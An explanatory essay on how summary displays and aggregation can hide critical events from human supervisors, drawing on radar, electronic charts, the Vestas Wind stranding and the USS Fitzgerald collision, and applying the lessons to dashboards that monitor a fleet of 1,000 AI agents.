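# Summary displays and target clutter in human supervision of automated systems

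## How a single event is lost on the way to the supervisor

In supervisory control, a person gives tasks to automated systems, watches them work and steps in when something goes wrong. These systems, or agents, may be ships, drones, factory robots or AI programs that act on their own. A supervisor with many agents usually works from a summary display, a screen that shows the state of many agents or events with a smaller set of marks or numbers. This gives the supervisor less to watch, but it can leave out the event they most need to see.

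The idea of supervisory control is older than AI agents. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, derives the term from the way a manager deals with staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff work out the details and then summarize the results. A computer can take the staff's place. In the strict sense of the term, the computer senses, acts and corrects itself, while the person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then. A broader sense also covers a computer that only condenses data for display, or that turns a general command into detailed ones without checking the result. The two can look alike to the supervisor, because everything arrives through the computer in both cases.

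Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. A summary display mostly supports monitoring, but losing an event at that stage also impairs the rest of the cycle, because supervisors cannot respond to an event they have not seen or use it to improve later plans.

### Why summaries are unavoidable

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each takes 200 actions an hour, such as reading a file, sending a message, changing a record or making a payment. Suppose also that one action in 100,000 is seriously harmful. Together, the agents take 200,000 actions an hour, and on average two of those are seriously harmful. This running example uses invented figures to keep the arithmetic easy.

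A person who tried to read every action would have 18 milliseconds for each. Watching a few agents closely also does not help much, because any one agent takes a harmful action only about once in 500 hours. A supervisor who followed a single agent through a 40-hour week would have roughly a one in thirteen chance of seeing a harmful action.

Sheridan and Hennessy also concluded, without using numbers, that the supervisor of a complex, partly autonomous system cannot be aware of all events at once. Their ideal system would therefore supply all the information a particular decision requires and no more, in the most understandable form, with alerts for conditions that may need attention and suggestions for what to do. Choosing what to leave out is hard because the designer has to know in advance which decisions the supervisor will face. Sheridan and Hennessy also observe that a person at one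 level of a layered system tends to find activity at other levels obscure, which is efficient in normal operation but makes an abnormal state very difficult to assess. These are expert judgements from a workshop, not experimental results, although the arithmetic in the example hardly needs experimental support.

How much a supervisor loses by seeing only a summary depends on the kind of event. If agents sometimes respond slowly, one slow response matters little, and the supervisor can learn most of what there is to know from the average. But the harm from an individually consequential event does not depend on how many others like it occur. A single payment of the company's reserves to a fraudster, for example, is a disaster even if the other 199,999 actions that hour went well.

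### From echo to symbol on a ship's radar

Ships' officers have long used radar, which is a display of this kind. It is an imperfect case of supervisory control because the officer on watch can steer only one of the ships on the screen, but the steps between an event and the officer seeing it are unusually well documented.

A radar antenna sends out a very short pulse of radio energy, and the receiver picks up whatever an object reflects. As the navigation-manual chapter *Radar Navigation* explains, distance follows from the delay:

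range = ½ × C × t

Here C is the speed of light, about 162,000 nautical miles a second, and t is the time between the pulse and its echo. An echo from a ship 10 nautical miles away returns in about a ten-thousandth of a second. The radar sends perhaps a thousand pulses a second while its antenna turns, so each echo has a direction as well as a distance, and the screen brightens at the matching point.

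Some information is lost before any software processes it. The radar can separate two objects on the same bearing only if they are more than half a pulse length apart, which is about 150 metres for a one-microsecond pulse. Objects closer together than that merge into one echo. Several ships in a line may look like an island, according to *Radar Navigation*, and a ship at anchor near the shore may look like a small peninsula.

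*Adoption of the revised performance standards for radar equipment*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets minimum requirements for radar installed from July 2008 onwards. It calls for a control that sets the threshold, the level a signal must pass before the screen shows it. In clear conditions, the radar must show certain reference targets, at stated distances, in at least 8 of 10 scans, with a false-alarm probability (the chance that noise alone crosses the threshold and appears as a target) of one in 10,000.

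The system combines repeated detections of one object into a track, which it treats as a single moving object with a course and speed. IMO allows one minute to show the trend of a newly selected target's motion and three minutes to show its predicted motion. Many trackers also don't display a new track until, say, three of the last five sweeps have matched it. This keeps noise off the screen but delays the first display of a real ship.

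The officer also chooses a range scale, the distance from the centre of the picture to its edge. The required scales run from 0.25 to 24 nautical miles. Switching from the 3-mile scale to the 24-mile scale shows 64 times as much sea and shrinks every distance on the screen to an eighth.

An automatic radar plotting aid (ARPA) computes course, speed and closest approach for the targets that the officer or the system has selected. It need not follow every echo, so IMO's *Performance Standards for Automatic Radar Plotting Aids (ARPAs)* (1995) require a symbol on each one that it does follow. An echo without the symbol may still be a ship on a collision course, but the ARPA has not computed its course, speed or closest approach.

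The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio broadcast in which a ship gives its own identity, position, course and speed. It identifies the ships behind radar echoes, but only if the transmitter works and the data are accurate. IMO has revised its *Performance standards for a universal shipborne automatic identification system (AIS)*, citing the need to prevent tampering with ships' identity data. Where the AIS report and the radar track agree closely enough, the display merges them into one symbol. If they later diverge, the display shows two symbols again, but the radar standard specifies that no alarm should sound, so an officer has to notice the split unaided.

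An electronic chart display (ECDIS) shows the ship's position on a digital chart. IMO adopted new *Performance Standards for Electronic Chart Display and Information Systems (ECDIS)* in 2022. The display has a base layer that nobody can switch off, but IMO does not intend this layer alone to be sufficient for safe navigation. The fuller standard display appears first, and the officer may then alter it. When chart data share the screen with radar, the radar takes priority, and the officer must be able to remove the chart with a single action.

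### Three kinds of clutter

People use the word "clutter" for three different troubles, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

Radar clutter consists of unwanted echoes, typically from waves and rain. It is usually strongest close to the ship, and the weak echo of a buoy is easily lost in it. Turning down the gain removes weak signals from real targets as well as from the sea. *Radar Navigation* cautions that using the gain and anti-clutter controls against false echoes always risks losing buoys and small boats. It is less risky to watch the display over several turns of the antenna. Real targets stay roughly where they were while wave echoes move about at random, so an officer can often tell them apart even when they are equally strong.

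Target clutter occurs when every mark on the screen is a real object, but there are too many of them. It occurs in busy waters, such as those off Japan where the destroyer USS Fitzgerald and a container ship collided in 2017. Improving the sensor does not help, because a better radar would show more ships, and any filter that removes marks hides real objects.

Display clutter is an amount or arrangement of displayed items that makes it slower or less reliable to find one of them. Moacdieh and Sarter (2017), in *The Effects of Data Density, Display Organization, and Stress on Search Performance*, name data density and display organisation as its two main aspects. Designers can sometimes fix poor organisation, unlike the other kinds of clutter, by moving items without removing any.

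Display clutter and target clutter overlap in practice. IMO's radar standard provides for a filter on "sleeping" AIS targets, which are ships that the screen marks with a bare symbol and no further data. The filter's stated purpose is to reduce display clutter, but each symbol represents a real vessel, so an officer who applies it is reducing target clutter and accepting the risk of hiding a ship that matters. To limit that risk, the standard requires the screen to show the filter's status, and it lets the officer filter by distance or class of ship but not delete individual AIS targets.

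### Hits, misses and false alarms

Any system that reports some events and not others can be right in two ways and wrong in two. These are the four outcomes in the running example.

| | Harmful action (about 2 an hour) | Harmless action (about 199,998 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| System reports it | Hit | False alarm |
| System does not report it | Miss | Correct silence |

The two columns differ in size by a factor of 100,000, and this shapes most of what a designer can do. A checker that wrongly flagged only one harmless action in 10,000 would still produce 20 false alarms an hour, against two real events at most. (The radar standard uses the same fraction, but for noise in a receiver, so the likeness is one of arithmetic only.)

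The table also describes the system's performance, not the supervisor's. Even when the system scores a hit, the supervisor may miss the event because they haven't read the report on the screen.

### Seven places to lose an event

Seven stages separate a harmful event from a useful response. A sensor or log has to register the event, and its signal has to pass a threshold. The signal then has to remain detectable after aggregation, which replaces many values with one, and the screen has to draw it large enough to see. Finally, the supervisor has to find it among other items, understand it, and act. The order varies somewhat (radar merges neighbouring echoes before applying any threshold), but each stage leaves its own traces for later investigators.

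When sensing fails, there is no record of the event. A ship may be in the radar's blind sector behind a mast, for example, or an AI agent may act through a channel that nobody logs. Investigators learn of the event from the damage, since the record looks the same as if nothing had happened.

A threshold failure leaves a faint signal in the raw data, and if someone kept that data, replaying it with a lower threshold can reveal the signal. IMO requires a radar to send its display data to the ship's voyage data recorder, but a recording of the display does not include echoes that the gain control had already removed. An investigator who has only this recording may be unable to tell a threshold failure from a sensing failure.

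Aggregation produces the most awkward evidence because none of it is false. The log records the harmful action with its correct time, and the dashboard showed a correct figure. In the running example, 99.999% of actions are harmless, so a screen that rounds to one decimal place shows 100.0% every hour, even in hours with two disasters.

If the event was on the screen but too small, or hidden under another symbol, a saved image contains it, and an investigator who knows where to look can enlarge the spot. If the supervisor failed to find it among other items, it is visible in the image without enlargement. Investigators can easily conclude in such cases that the supervisor was inattentive, because anyone who already knows which mark mattered sees it immediately. The supervisor had to pick it out from all the others without that knowledge.

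In a failure of understanding, the supervisor remembers the item but mistook it for something else. *Radar Navigation* describes an overhead power cable, such as the one across the Straits of Messina, whose echo looks like a ship approaching on a steady bearing. The officer changes course to avoid it, but the echo stays on the same bearing. The record shows prompt and sensible action to avoid a ship that did not exist. If the officer instead dismisses a real ship as a false echo, there is hardly any action to record.

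At the last stage, the supervisor understands the event correctly but the harm still happens, either because they understood too late or because no control on the screen could stop it. In the first case, the record shows a correct diagnosis made too late to prevent the harm.

The stages multiply. If p₁ is the probability that an event passes the first stage, p₂ the probability that it passes the second once it has passed the first, and so on, then

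P(the supervisor acts) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₇

If the probability of success is 95% at every stage, the product is about 70%. An eight-hour shift in the running example contains 16 harmful actions on average, and the supervisor would fail to act on about five of them, although no single stage looks bad. Improving one stage can also worsen another. A lower threshold raises p₂, but it puts more items on the screen and so tends to reduce p₅, the chance of finding the right one. A designer who measures only the stage being improved can easily lower the overall probability.

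### What must never be hidden

A summary has to leave things out, so the design begins with a list of the events it must never omit, along with the time available to act on each.

IMO's radar standard contains something close to such a list. The system must raise an alarm when it predicts that a tracked target's closest point of approach will be too near and too soon. It must also alert the officer when it loses a tracked target, when it is about to reach its target limit, and when the picture freezes. The last two conditions concern the display itself and are easy to forget, because a frozen screen looks like one on which nothing is happening.

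The list has gaps. The officer sets the limits for the collision alarm, so a careless setting can keep it from sounding. By default, the alarm covers activated AIS targets but not sleeping ones. A ship shown as a sleeping target can therefore come close without an alarm, unless the radar is tracking it or the officer has set the system to include or activate the target.

The available time runs from when an event could first appear on the screen until nobody can prevent or limit the harm. It has to cover the system's delay and the supervisor's search, judgement and response. The radar standard allows up to three minutes for a target's predicted motion to appear. Two vessels closing at 40 knots cover two nautical miles in that time, so if a small boat is first detected at that distance, its predicted motion may not appear until the boat reaches the ship.

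For the company with 1,000 agents, the list might include a payment to an unknown account, which the bank could still stop within half an hour, and the copying of customer records to an outside server, where stopping the agent within a few minutes might limit the loss. It might also include the deletion of a database that has no backup. No display can help with the deletion because there is no time to respond, so the company has to make the agent wait for approval before it acts.

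## Choosing the scale of the view

Once designers have listed the events that must stay visible and the time available to act on each, they can start on the display. The scale comes first because a wider view shows events earlier but makes their marks smaller. On a radar picture, this tradeoff is easy to calculate.

### What zooming out does to a ship

Take a round radar picture with a radius of 500 pixels. On a range scale of R nautical miles, each of 1,852 metres, one pixel covers

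(1,852 × R) ÷ 500 metres

The table applies this to a ship 222 metres (728 feet) long. That is the length the US Navy gives for the ACX Crystal, the container ship that collided with the USS Fitzgerald in 2017. The last column assumes a closing speed of 30 knots, roughly that of those two ships.

| Range scale | One pixel covers | Length of a 222 m ship | Time from edge to centre at 30 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
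| 24 miles | 89 m | 2.5 pixels | 48 minutes |
| 12 miles | 44 m | 5 pixels | 24 minutes |
| 6 miles | 22 m | 10 pixels | 12 minutes |
| 3 miles | 11 m | 20 pixels | 6 minutes |

Halving the range scale doubles the ship's length on the screen but also halves the warning time. A sharper screen doesn't change this much. If the picture has a radius of 16 centimetres, the ship is 0.8 millimetres long on the 24-mile scale, whatever the screen's resolution.

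Movement also looks smaller on a wider scale. A ship approaching at 30 knots takes about six seconds to cross one pixel on the 24-mile scale, but only 0.7 seconds on the 3-mile scale, so an officer using the wider scale has to wait longer to see the ship change course.

### What zooming in cannot separate

The size of an echo on a radar screen depends partly on the radar, and two nearby ships can merge into one mark at any magnification. The table leaves out both effects because it treats a radar picture as a scale drawing.

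The depth of an echo, measured along the line from the antenna, depends on how long each pulse lasts. A single buoy produces a mark half a pulse length deep, which is 150 metres for a one-microsecond pulse, or 13.5 pixels on the 3-mile scale. Two buoys on the same bearing merge when they are less than half a pulse length apart, because the farther buoy's echo begins to arrive before the nearer one's has ended.

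The antenna receives an echo from a buoy for as long as any part of the beam passes over it, so the screen shows the buoy as an arc about as wide as the beam. A one-degree beam is about 194 metres wide at 6 miles and 388 metres wide at 12 miles. Two ships side by side and 300 metres apart would therefore appear as one echo at 12 miles, and as two only when they were a little over 9 miles away.

Shorter pulses can separate ships at slightly different distances from the radar, but they carry less energy, so distant objects return weaker echoes. Many marine radars use short pulses on the close range scales and long ones on the wide scales. On such a radar, zooming in may separate ships that had merged into one echo because they were at similar distances. Zooming in doesn't narrow the beam, so ships that had merged because they were side by side still appear as a single, larger echo.

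For the same reason, the size of a mark is a poor guide to the size of a ship. At 12 miles, a one-degree beam can make a fishing boat and a container ship appear as arcs of similar width. A weak echo may even produce a narrower mark than a small object would, because the echo passes the threshold only near the middle of the beam.

### The reef that was missing from the chart

Zooming out on a radar makes a ship smaller but leaves it in the picture, whereas zooming out on many electronic charts removes features altogether. A raster chart is a scanned image of a paper chart, so zooming only changes its size. A vector chart stores its features separately, and the publisher decides which ones appear at each scale. Some removal is unavoidable, since a paper chart of nearly a square metre has to fit on a screen perhaps 20 centimetres across.

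On the evening of 29 November 2014, the yacht Vestas Wind ran onto the Cargados Carajos Shoals, northeast of Mauritius, at about 16 knots. It was ten days out from Cape Town in the round-the-world Volvo Ocean Race. All nine people on board survived, some with minor injuries. Oxenbould, Honey and Hawley (2015) concluded in *Independent Report into the Stranding of Vestas Wind* that the crew had no idea of any danger nearby.

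The navigator and the skipper had looked at the shoals on the electronic chart several times and believed the water was at least 40 metres deep. At the scales they used, the chart showed no reef or land, only a blue area with five depths ranging from 20 to 82 metres. The most prominent was 46, near the middle. The 20 was hard to make out against a contour line, but reading it correctly would not have saved them, because the yacht needed less than 5 metres of water.

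The reef was large enough to draw. The dangers extend for about 36 nautical miles from north to south, which would be two centimetres on the chart's first detailed level (about 1:3.3 million) and six centimetres on the second (about 1:1.1 million). The reef was missing from both levels and from most of the third. Yet Oxenbould and colleagues found it on a British paper chart at 1:3.5 million and on every other official paper chart they checked. The reef was lost when the publisher chose what to keep at each level, and the researchers call the omission inexplicable.

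The investigators' account does not include the publisher's explanation. The company supplied some information but insisted on reviewing the report, so the investigators did not use that information. The publisher's licence did warn customers to use the charts only as a supplement to official ones.

The crew also had several chances to find the reef. The detailed charts were licensed for only one of the yacht's two laptops at a time, and it is unclear which one the navigator was using when he zoomed in. The reef would have appeared on the licensed laptop if he had zoomed in further, but it would not have appeared on the other at any zoom level. He had paper charts on board but did not check them for dangers. He had little time to study that part of the ocean ashore because the race organisers had opened it to the fleet only on the evening before the start.

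The software could also outline areas where more detailed charts existed. The navigator had switched these outlines on but did not act on them. Most navigators on the other yachts noticed the outlines, a caution area or the blue shading, and were surprised by what they found when they zoomed in. The program also showed the most detailed chart only if the user zoomed in from inside the outline. Someone who zoomed in just outside it and then moved the view across the reef would see a highly magnified picture without the reef in it.

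Oxenbould and colleagues list the claimed advantages of official electronic charts, which national hydrographic offices produce. One is a rule that reefs and islands cannot disappear at any display scale, because they belong to the permanent base layer. The racing software of the time could not use these charts.

### The collision of the USS Fitzgerald

Unlike the Vestas Wind's crew, who never learned of the reef, some people on the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had seen the ships around them in good time, while others aboard had a poor picture of those ships. At about 1:30 a.m. on 17 June 2017, the destroyer was heading south off Japan at 22 knots, across the coastal shipping route to Tokyo. The ACX Crystal, on that route, struck the destroyer's starboard side, and seven sailors died.

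The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, led the inquiry. Its report, *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020), describes two teams watching the traffic from separate rooms. The bridge team steered the destroyer and mainly used the SPS-73 radar. A second team, in an interior room, the combat information center (CIC), was supposed to track nearby ships and report them to the bridge. It mainly used another radar, the SPS-67.

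The man coordinating the CIC's picture of surface traffic took a short break and returned between 1:15 and 1:20. He scanned his radar and saw nothing, although the ACX Crystal was about 6.5 miles away at 1:19. He knew that a colleague's SPS-67 screen had a lot of clutter, but he did not tell his supervisors, who could have asked a technician to look at it. Several members of the team told investigators that no ship was close enough to plot, but images from the ship's navigation system showed numerous ships within the distance at which the captain's orders required tracking.

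The SPS-73 supplied those contacts to a navigation console in the same room. Neither the coordinator nor his colleague looked at that console or switched his own screen to the SPS-73, and NTSB concluded that they would have seen the ships if they had. NTSB attributed the CIC's failure to the clutter and the unused SPS-73 picture, not to the range scale, so the accident is not evidence that zooming out hid the ACX Crystal.

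Another member of the team was operating a night-vision camera. He told investigators he had seen about 80 to 100 vessels in total since the watch began at 10 p.m. Shortly before the collision, a new AIS contact appeared and the coordinator asked him to look towards it. He found a different ship, turned the camera further to the right and saw the ACX Crystal. It was so close that he froze for about eight seconds.

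According to an internal Navy report by Rear Admiral Brian Fort that Navy Times (2019) obtained, one petty officer in this room was pressing a button about 1,000 times an hour to track four or five ships by hand. At one press every 3.6 seconds, he could update each ship every 14 to 18 seconds. The radar could have tracked 50 ships automatically, but the crew believed that the feature caused problems and left it off. Fort testified that this was a lot of activity but not vigilance. Pressing the button so often must also have left the petty officer little time to look for ships he was not already tracking.

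The two investigations disagree about the equipment. The NTSB listed only one reported malfunction on the bridge or in the CIC, a radar display that the crew had shut down, and concluded that it played no role. Fort found that the SPS-67 was degraded, its remote control was broken and the laptop showing AIS data crashed constantly. He also recorded a history of faults in the navigation system, although the NTSB found that the system's contacts were available in both rooms that night. Fort wrote his report partly to help government lawyers defend against lawsuits, and the Navy had tried to keep it private. His findings help explain why the crew had stopped relying on some of their screens.

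However, a better picture in the CIC might not have prevented the collision, because the bridge team already knew about the ships. The officer of the deck, who was in charge there, detected ships ahead on radar at about 12 miles, some 22 minutes before the impact. (The NTSB gives three ships in its summary and two in its analysis.) She had trouble getting the radar to track them at first, but she saw the ACX Crystal's lights at about 10 miles. When the ACX Crystal was about 4 miles away, the radar had already computed that it would pass three-quarters of a mile behind the destroyer.

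The captain's orders required her to call him about any ship due to pass within 3 miles, but she did not call. A junior officer suggested slowing down, but she thought that would make things worse. At 1:22 the bridge ordered a 10-degree turn to the right, and investigators could not establish why. The NTSB calculated that, without the turn, the destroyer would have passed about half a mile ahead of the ACX Crystal. The US Navy's earlier account describes a constant course instead.

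The NTSB found that the probable cause was the bridge team's failure to take early and substantial action, since the rules required the Fitzgerald to give way. It listed poor cooperation between the bridge and the CIC as a contributing factor, along with the captain's planning, the Navy's oversight of scheduling, training and fatigue, and the conduct of the officer on watch on the ACX Crystal. A clear picture in the CIC would have given the ship a second chance to avoid the collision only if someone had passed the information to the bridge. According to Navy Times, Fort found that the crews in the two rooms had not communicated at all before the collision.

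The bridge team's own difficulty may have been partly due to target clutter. The US Navy concluded that the officer of the deck at first mistook the ACX Crystal for another ship that would pass at a greater distance. Three ships were following nearly parallel courses, so she could have seen all three and still applied the wrong ship's predicted path to the most dangerous one.

The other ship, the ACX Crystal, provides a better example of a small mark. Its second officer was using a radar on the 12-mile scale, on which the 154-metre destroyer Fitzgerald would be about 3.5 pixels long in the 500-pixel picture. The Fitzgerald's designers had also shaped it to return a weak echo, and its mark looked much smaller than that of a merchant ship of the same length. The mark came and went at first but was steady by 1:15. The officer had selected more than two dozen larger marks for tracking but never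 this one. The mark had no label because the destroyer was not broadcasting on AIS.

The NTSB could not determine why he selected some ships and not others. The destroyer's mark was small, but he had also selected some smaller marks, so size may not explain why he overlooked it. The mark was faint but possible to find, since officers on a third ship, the Wan Hai 266, had their radar tracking the Fitzgerald from 7.3 miles away.

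### Choosing a scale and guarding against its faults

Neither investigation tested a new display, so the case for the remedies below rests on the geometry and on how the two accidents unfolded.

Displays should show a wide view and a close view side by side on the same screen, because a second view is useful only where the supervisor is already looking. Both the yacht and the CIC had a second screen that could have helped. On the Vestas Wind, a small chart plotter included the reef, and at the range the crew normally used for watching other vessels, it could have given them 45 minutes to an hour of warning. But the navigator was asleep and nobody else was at his station. He saw the reef on the plotter only after the yacht had hit it.

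Showing two pictures at once takes up space. If two round pictures have to fit into the width of one, each has half the radius, and the ACX Crystal shrinks to 1.2 pixels on the 24-mile scale and 10 on the 3-mile scale. The close view is then no sharper than a single full-sized picture on the 6-mile scale. The supervisor also has to match ships between the two pictures, though the display can help by highlighting a selected ship in both.

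A close view also needs a centre. On a radar, the natural centre is the officer's own ship, but a company with 1,000 AI agents has no equivalent. A close view of one agent leaves out the other 999, so the designer needs a rule for choosing which agent to show, and the rule will sometimes be wrong.

A display can easily show its scale as a number or a bar in the corner, which protects a supervisor who has forgotten how far they zoomed out. This would not have been enough on the Vestas Wind, where the chart could be highly magnified and still lack detail. A display that loads its detail in levels should therefore show the level as well as the magnification, and mark the places where more detail exists. The chart outlines marked such places, and they helped several navigators but failed one. They are a useful cue, but not a safeguard for anything on the list of what must never be hidden.

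Items on that list need a symbol of at least a minimum size at every scale. On the 24-mile scale, a symbol 10 pixels wide covers 889 metres of sea, so in busy waters the symbols will overlap, and ships that the radar had separated will merge on the screen.

The display can also return to a safe scale by itself after the supervisor has zoomed in. A safe scale covers at least the closing speed multiplied by the warning time. The Fitzgerald's captain wanted a report when a ship was 5 miles away or 20 minutes from its closest approach, whichever came first. At a closing speed of 30 knots, a ship covers 10 miles in 20 minutes. The 6-mile scale would show it about eight minutes too late, so the 12-mile scale is the smallest that is wide enough. At 40 knots the distance is more than 13 miles, which requires the 24-mile scale.

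However, the picture may change while a supervisor is studying it. If this happens often, supervisors will look for a way to turn the feature off, as the Fitzgerald's crew did with automatic tracking. A less disruptive design keeps the close view unchanged and opens the wide one beside it, or gives the supervisor a few seconds to postpone the change.

For the company with 1,000 agents, the close view may be the safe one. Suppose its dashboard shows the last 24 hours on a timeline 1,000 pixels wide. Each pixel then covers 86 seconds and 4,800 actions, however the display combines them. If an agent starts copying customer records to an outside server and the supervisor has five minutes to stop it, those five minutes occupy 3.5 pixels, compared with 83 on a one-hour timeline. The display should probably return to the last hour, since the supervisor can no longer stop most of what happened earlier.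 But an agent that copies only a few records each hour might show up only on the longer timeline, so the supervisor still needs to check it occasionally.

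## Choosing what to aggregate

A 24-hour timeline on which each pixel covers 4,800 actions has to show those actions as a single mark, and a summary of 1,000 agents often has to reduce 1,000 values to one number. The designer can use a mean, a maximum, a percentile or a count. Each of these can stay almost the same during an event that greatly changes another, so the choice depends on which events the supervisor must not miss.

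### One agent among a thousand

Suppose N agents each report how many files they opened in the last hour. The numbers vary by chance with a standard deviation of s, which is roughly their typical distance from the average. The agents are also independent, so a busy hour for one has no bearing on the others. If one agent opens d extra files, the mean rises by only

d ÷ N

The mean also varies by chance from hour to hour. Its typical variation, the standard error, is

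s ÷ √N

Dividing the first by the second gives d ÷ (s√N), which shrinks as N grows. Adding agents makes the mean steadier, but it reduces the effect of the extra files on the mean faster.

Now suppose the supervisor accepts a false alarm in 0.1% of hours. If the numbers follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the alarm limit has to be 3.09 standard errors above the usual mean. With 1,000 agents, one agent has an even chance of pushing the mean past that limit when

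d = 3.09 × s × √1,000 ≈ 98s

If agents usually open about 50 files an hour, with a standard deviation of 10, that agent would have to open almost 1,000 extra files.

The maximum works much better here. Its limit has to be high because the highest of 1,000 ordinary values is usually more than 3s above the average. To keep the false-alarm rate for the whole group at 0.1%, the rate for each agent can be only about one in a million, which puts the limit at 4.75s above the average. An agent with 48 extra files therefore has an even chance of exceeding it.

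The maximum can hide a change in one agent, though, if another agent's count is always higher. If one agent's job is to open 500 files an hour, it sets the maximum every hour, and the supervisor won't see another agent go from 50 files to 400. The display should first compare each agent with its own usual level and then take the largest difference. It should also name the agent so that the supervisor knows which one to check.

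### Many agents that drift a little

The mean does better when many agents change together. Suppose a faulty update makes 49 of the 1,000 agents drift upwards by 2s each. The mean rises by 0.098s, or 3.1 standard errors, so it has an even chance of passing its limit. Each drifting agent has a 0.3% chance of passing 4.75s, so the chance that at least one does is about 14%.

But a simple count of the agents more than 2.5 standard deviations above the usual level would do better than either. With 1,000 ordinary agents, the count averages about six and reaches 16 in fewer than 0.1% of hours. With 49 agents drifting, it averages 21 and reaches 16 in about 90% of hours.

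The table gives the chance that each aggregate reaches its limit in a given hour, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% or slightly less for each.

| Change among 1,000 agents | Mean | Count of agents above 2.5s | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent off by 4.75s | 0.2% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 20 agents off by 2.5s | 7% | 56% | 22% |
| 49 agents off by 2s | 50% | 92% | 14% |
| All 1,000 agents off by 0.1s | 53% | 1% | 0.2% |

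The count depends on a level that the designer must choose in advance, and 2.5s will not always be a good choice. Higher criticism is a statistical method that tries many levels. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) takes the name from the statistician John Tukey, who told his students about a young psychologist with 250 test results. The psychologist was proud that eleven were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce about 12.5.

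For each level, let α be the share of ordinary agents beyond it. The method compares α with the share of agents actually found there, and takes the highest score over all levels:

HC = maximum over α of √N × (share found − α) ÷ √(α × (1 − α))

With the 20 agents off by 2.5s, an average of 36 agents exceed 2s, compared with about 23 by chance, which gives a score of 2.8. Above 2.5s, the count is 16 instead of 6, and the score is 4.0. Above 3s, it is 7.5 instead of 1.3, and the score is 5.3. The evidence is therefore clearest at a threshold larger than the drift itself. Donoho and Jin found the same in their theory, because ordinary values become rare faster than deviating ones as the threshold rises.

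Donoho and Jin also worked out when higher criticism is worth using. In very large groups, the maximum is as good as any method if no more than about N^¼ agents deviate, while a sum or mean can register the change only if more than about √N do. Between those bounds, which would be about 6 and 32 for 1,000 agents, higher criticism can detect deviations that are too small for the maximum. The bounds are only rough guides, since the proofs concern groups that grow without limit, and Donoho and Jin leave open how well the theory describes small ones. The theory can be a poor guide even for large groups. With a million measurements, of which 1,000 are off by 1.2 standard deviations, the expected higher criticism score is 1.6, while noise alone typically reaches about 2.3.

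A strict false-alarm rate causes another difficulty. At very high levels, the number of agents expected by chance is far below one, so a single agent there produces a very large score. Donoho and Jin's formula implies that the most extreme agent alone will push the score above 32 about once in 1,000 ordinary hours. A limit of 32 is therefore effectively the limit for the maximum again, and the 20 drifting agents would seldom reach it.

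Their remedy is to leave out levels at which chance predicts less than one agent. But a single deviating agent then adds only about 1 to the score, no matter how far off it is, so a display that uses this version also needs to show the maximum.

### What the calculation assumes

Agents that use the same model or the same database may well have busy hours together. If ρ is the correlation between any two agents, the standard error of the mean is no longer s ÷ √N but

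s × √((1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N)

A correlation of only 0.01 between agents raises the standard deviation of the mean from 0.032s to 0.105s. The mean would then detect the 49 drifting agents in less than 2% of hours instead of half, and adding more agents would hardly help. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) cites several versions of higher criticism that statisticians have developed for correlated data.

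It is also doubtful that the data follow a normal distribution. In a normal distribution, about one value in a billion is more than six standard deviations above the average. Yet when Brendan Gregg surveyed hundreds of cloud computer systems, more than 95% had outliers of that size in their response times, according to Triton DataCenter's *Visualizations for Outliers and Multimodal Latency*. At least 20% also had several clusters of response times, so the average might be close to few of the actual response times.

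If AI agents behave similarly, a limit of 4.75s will produce far more false alarms than planned. The designer can instead set the limit from past records, but collecting a million readings takes six weeks with one reading an hour from each of 1,000 agents. On average, only one of those readings will be beyond a one-in-a-million level.

### Percentages and percentiles

In the running example, the share of harmless actions rounds to 100.0% even though two actions an hour are harmful. Harmful actions would have to increase more than fifty-fold, to over 100 an hour, before the screen showed 99.9%. More decimal places would help a little, but if harmful actions doubled, the supervisor would have to notice a change from 99.999% to 99.998%. The same doubling would be easier to see in a count of harmful actions, which would go from 2 to 4.

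A count still treats all harmful actions alike. Two wrong five-dollar refunds give the same count as two payments that empty the company's accounts, so the display might show the largest payment beside the count and link both to the actions. The designer can also show harmful actions individually instead of aggregating them. *Data Abstraction for Visualizing Large Time Series* (Shurkhovetskyy, Andrienko and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes aggregation from methods that show only the data that meet preset criteria. Both approaches require the system to recognise harmful actions first, and any count will include its false alarms.

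An overall rate can also hide a problem in one group. tianpan.co's *Agent Fleet Observability*, a practitioner's 2026 blog post, calls a flat "error rate: 2%" nearly useless and recommends separate rates for each tool, model version and set of instructions. The post contains no data, but arithmetic supports the point. If 20 of 1,000 agents receive new instructions and their error rate rises from 2% to 16%, the overall rate rises only to 2.3%. However, small groups have noisier rates, and the more groups a supervisor watches, the more often one will look bad by chance.

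The same post recommends the 95th and 99th percentiles of cost over the mean, because a few agents caught in a loop can cost many times more than the rest. The 99th percentile is the value that 99% of agents do not exceed, so with 1,000 agents it does not depend on how high the top ten values are. If ten agents suddenly run up enormous bills, it rises no further than the highest bill among the other 990, but an eleventh such agent would make it jump. A percentile therefore suits a problem that affects a known share of the agents, such as a loop that catches 2% of them. It is a poor check when no single agent may overspend, because even the 99.9th percentile would leave out the most expensive of the 1,000.

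### Averages over time

Suppose an agent copies an entire customer table in five seconds and pushes the load on the company's database from 2% to 100%. On the 24-hour timeline, an 86-second pixel that shows the average load would show

(5 × 100% + 81 × 2%) ÷ 86 ≈ 7.7%

If the five seconds straddle two pixels, each may show only about 4.8%. On a week-long timeline, where a pixel covers ten minutes, the spike shrinks to 2.8%, which would give the supervisor no reason to investigate.

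Plotting the highest load in each pixel column, instead of the average, restores the spike to its full height. In *M4*, Jugel, Jerzak and colleagues (2014) apply this idea to line charts of very long records. M4 keeps up to four readings per pixel column: the lowest, the highest, the first and the last. In their example, an engineer wants to see the last 12 hours of readings from a sensor that takes 100 a second, or 4.3 million in total. A chart 1,000 pixels wide needs at most 4,000 of them.

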